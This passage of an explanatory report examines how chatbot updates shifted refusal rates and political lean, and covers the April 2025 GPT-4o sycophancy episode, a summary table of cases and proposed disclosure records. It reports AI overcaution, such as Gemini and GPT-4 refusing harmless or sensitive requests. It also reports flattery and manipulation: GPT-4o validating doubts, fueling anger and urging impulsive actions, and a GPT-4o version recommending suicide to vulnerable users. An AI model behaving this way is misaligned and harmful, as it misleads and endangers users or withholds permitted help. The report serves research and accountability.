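The average shift was 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ability tests, so part of its shift may be general damage. Averaged over the datasets, Ministral's refusal rate fell by 6.3 points, while that of Google's Gemma 3 4B rose by 3.8. GPT-4's 75-point drop on opinion questions in 2023 was much larger, so a stray batch of bad data is unlikely to have caused it. But Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, and another run might have given a different figure.

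Training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues retrained models that had already learned to decline dangerous requests, and found that even small amounts of ordinary data could make them more willing to help with those requests. OpenAI later found a related problem, which it had not known about, in an internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. This version sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. Further training on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. OpenAI thinks the original training to be helpful probably caused it, so the suicide recommendations may have been a side effect of deliberately removing refusals.

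### Political side effects

Developers train reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models score one political side higher than the other. They used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched by topic. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

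Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including one of school science questions and one of facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model favored left-leaning statements. Very little of the training data was political (about 2% in one dataset and under 1% in the others), and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether false statements and conservative ones shared a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A shared style could explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three.

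The lean varied by topic. The truthfulness models scored liberal statements about labor unions 0.23 points higher than conservative ones, but they scored conservative statements 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxes. A company that rewarded accuracy might accidentally shift its chatbot's politics in different directions on different subjects. However, Fulay and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward models.

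Gaebler and colleagues tested how training criteria affect a model's politics. They turned Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them to score answers. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, then trained three models on the answers they had picked. When they gave more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones, all three models moved right, even on topics left out of training. A company could clearly do this on purpose. But giving more weight to helpfulness also moved some models left, so a change with no political aim can cause a political shift. This doesn't explain the rightward shift that Liu and colleagues reported, but it makes an accidental cause more plausible.

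Some of the lean may come from the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the text used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.7 to 1 in the most balanced and 6.3 to 1 in the least. The two most lopsided datasets were from post-training. In the one family with data for every stage, the models already took the same sides before post-training, which suggests that post-training strengthened the lean instead of creating it. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models started further right and moved left during post-training.

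Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data (r averaged 0.88). Ceron and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the data caused the models' positions. Testing that would require training the same model twice, with and without the imbalance in the data.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* gave seven open models descriptions of people to imitate, some with explicit political cues. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction, but left-libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics. A company that edits a system prompt therefore has to test whether the edit had the intended effect.

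### The GPT-4o flattery episode

The best-documented side effect in a public chatbot is the flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, and all users had it by the next day. Sam Altman announced that it improved "both intelligence and personality", but users quickly complained that ChatGPT's flattery was absurd. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

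In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

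An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights are equal, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. Training favors whichever answer scores higher, so a small shift in weight can make it favor the flattering answer instead of the honest one.

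OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users with the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. These results could hardly have revealed the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will also rate it highly.

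The OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and discussed this before the release. In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt the behavior was "slightly" off. The company released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

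That explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more firmly that OpenAI's teams had identified the cause as the weight given to conversations that users liked. Neither account describes training the same update again without the thumbs-up reward, which would be the obvious test.

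The new reward may not have been the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, before the April update added the reward, yet Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The extreme flattery of April was therefore a side effect, but OpenAI knowingly kept a milder form of it. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. The April update was in general use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

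Other research suggests that flattery can enter a reward unintentionally. Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution, which discourages flattery, but found that flattery was one of the qualities the rankings rewarded. Penalizing it made the trained models much less likely to rate a poem or an argument higher just because the user liked it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models were still biased toward flattery, among other faults.

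### The main cases

In the table, "intended" means that the company chose the direction of a change, but not necessarily its size or every topic it affected.

| Shift | Announced? | Evidence for its cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers far fewer sensitive and opinion questions, June 2023 | The new snapshot, but not the refusals | Timing only | Unknown, though probably intended for sensitive questions |
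| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 move right on the Political Compass Test, 2023 | No | Timing only | Unknown |
| Gemini refuses harmless image requests, February 2024 | No | Google's later explanation | Side effect |
| Claude 3 refuses fewer harmless requests, March 2024 | Yes | Announced aim and outside tests | Intended |
| GPT-4o flatters its users, April 2025 | The update, but not the flattery | OpenAI's later explanation | Side effect |
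| Grok moves right, July 2025 | Yes, by Musk | Controlled tests of the system prompt | Mixed: the political shift was intended, the antisemitic posts were not |
| GPT-5 gives fewer flat refusals, August 2025 | Yes | Announced aim, outside tests and a controlled comparison of smaller models | Mixed: fewer refusals were intended, more mildly harmful answers probably were not |
| GPT-4.1 refuses more on Israel and GPT-5 on abortion, summer 2025 | No | Timing only | Unknown |
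| A ChatGPT-5 alias stops encouraging delusions, October 2025 | Yes, as better handling of distress | Announced aim and an outside test | Probably intended |
| grok-4-fast writes more contentious texts, 2025 | xAI told SpeechMap | Controlled change of the system prompt | Intended |
| Models drop medical disclaimers, 2022–2025 | No | A trend across releases | Unknown |

Companies willingly publicized most of the changes they intended, but unannounced changes may also have been deliberate. A company might instruct a model to avoid a subject without saying so publicly, and outsiders couldn't tell the resulting refusals from an unintended side effect.

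### What companies disclose and what would settle the unknown cases

In 2023 Chen and colleagues complained that it was unclear when and how OpenAI updated its models, which made results hard to reproduce and could break software built on them. This had not improved much by April 2025. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it later admitted that it had not described them in enough detail in its release notes. It did little to publicize the April update because it expected a subtle effect. Afterward, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

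The company's release notes have since covered changes as small as the shorter thinking time of January 2026. xAI and Anthropic publish their chatbots' system prompts. These disclosures help, but a system prompt is only one component of a chatbot, so the published prompt could not explain why Claude Opus 5 became more neutral for several days in September 2026.

A more useful record would give the date of each change, the share of users affected and the component altered. It would also include the aim, written before the release so that the company couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Refusal rates before and after each change, measured on a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts sorted by topic, would show where refusals had become more or less common.

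For updates that combine many changes, the record should also show what happens when developers leave out each change in turn. OpenAI already tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, but the changes behind the April update had each looked beneficial alone. Companies might reasonably keep some details of their safety filters private, since publishing them could help people evade the filters, but they could show those details to auditors in confidence.

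Such a record could settle several of the unknown cases. If OpenAI's log had no entry for GPT-4.1 between 18 August and 1 September 2025, the jump in refusals on Israel would most likely be chance. For abortion, a GPT-5 entry from the ten days before 2 September with a stated reason would show whether the company was reacting to political news or had changed something else.

Training records are needed to tell whether the older changes were intended. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusals that followed written rules, so comparing the rules for the March and June 2023 versions could show whether it had added one against giving opinions. For the political shift later that year, OpenAI would have to run the same questionnaire on any versions it saved between the June and November snapshots and find the stage at which the answers changed. For the decline in medical disclaimers, the instructions given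 to the people and models that graded answers might be enough. If graders were told to mark disclaimers down, the decline was intended. If the instructions didn't mention disclaimers, it is more likely that graders preferred answers without them.
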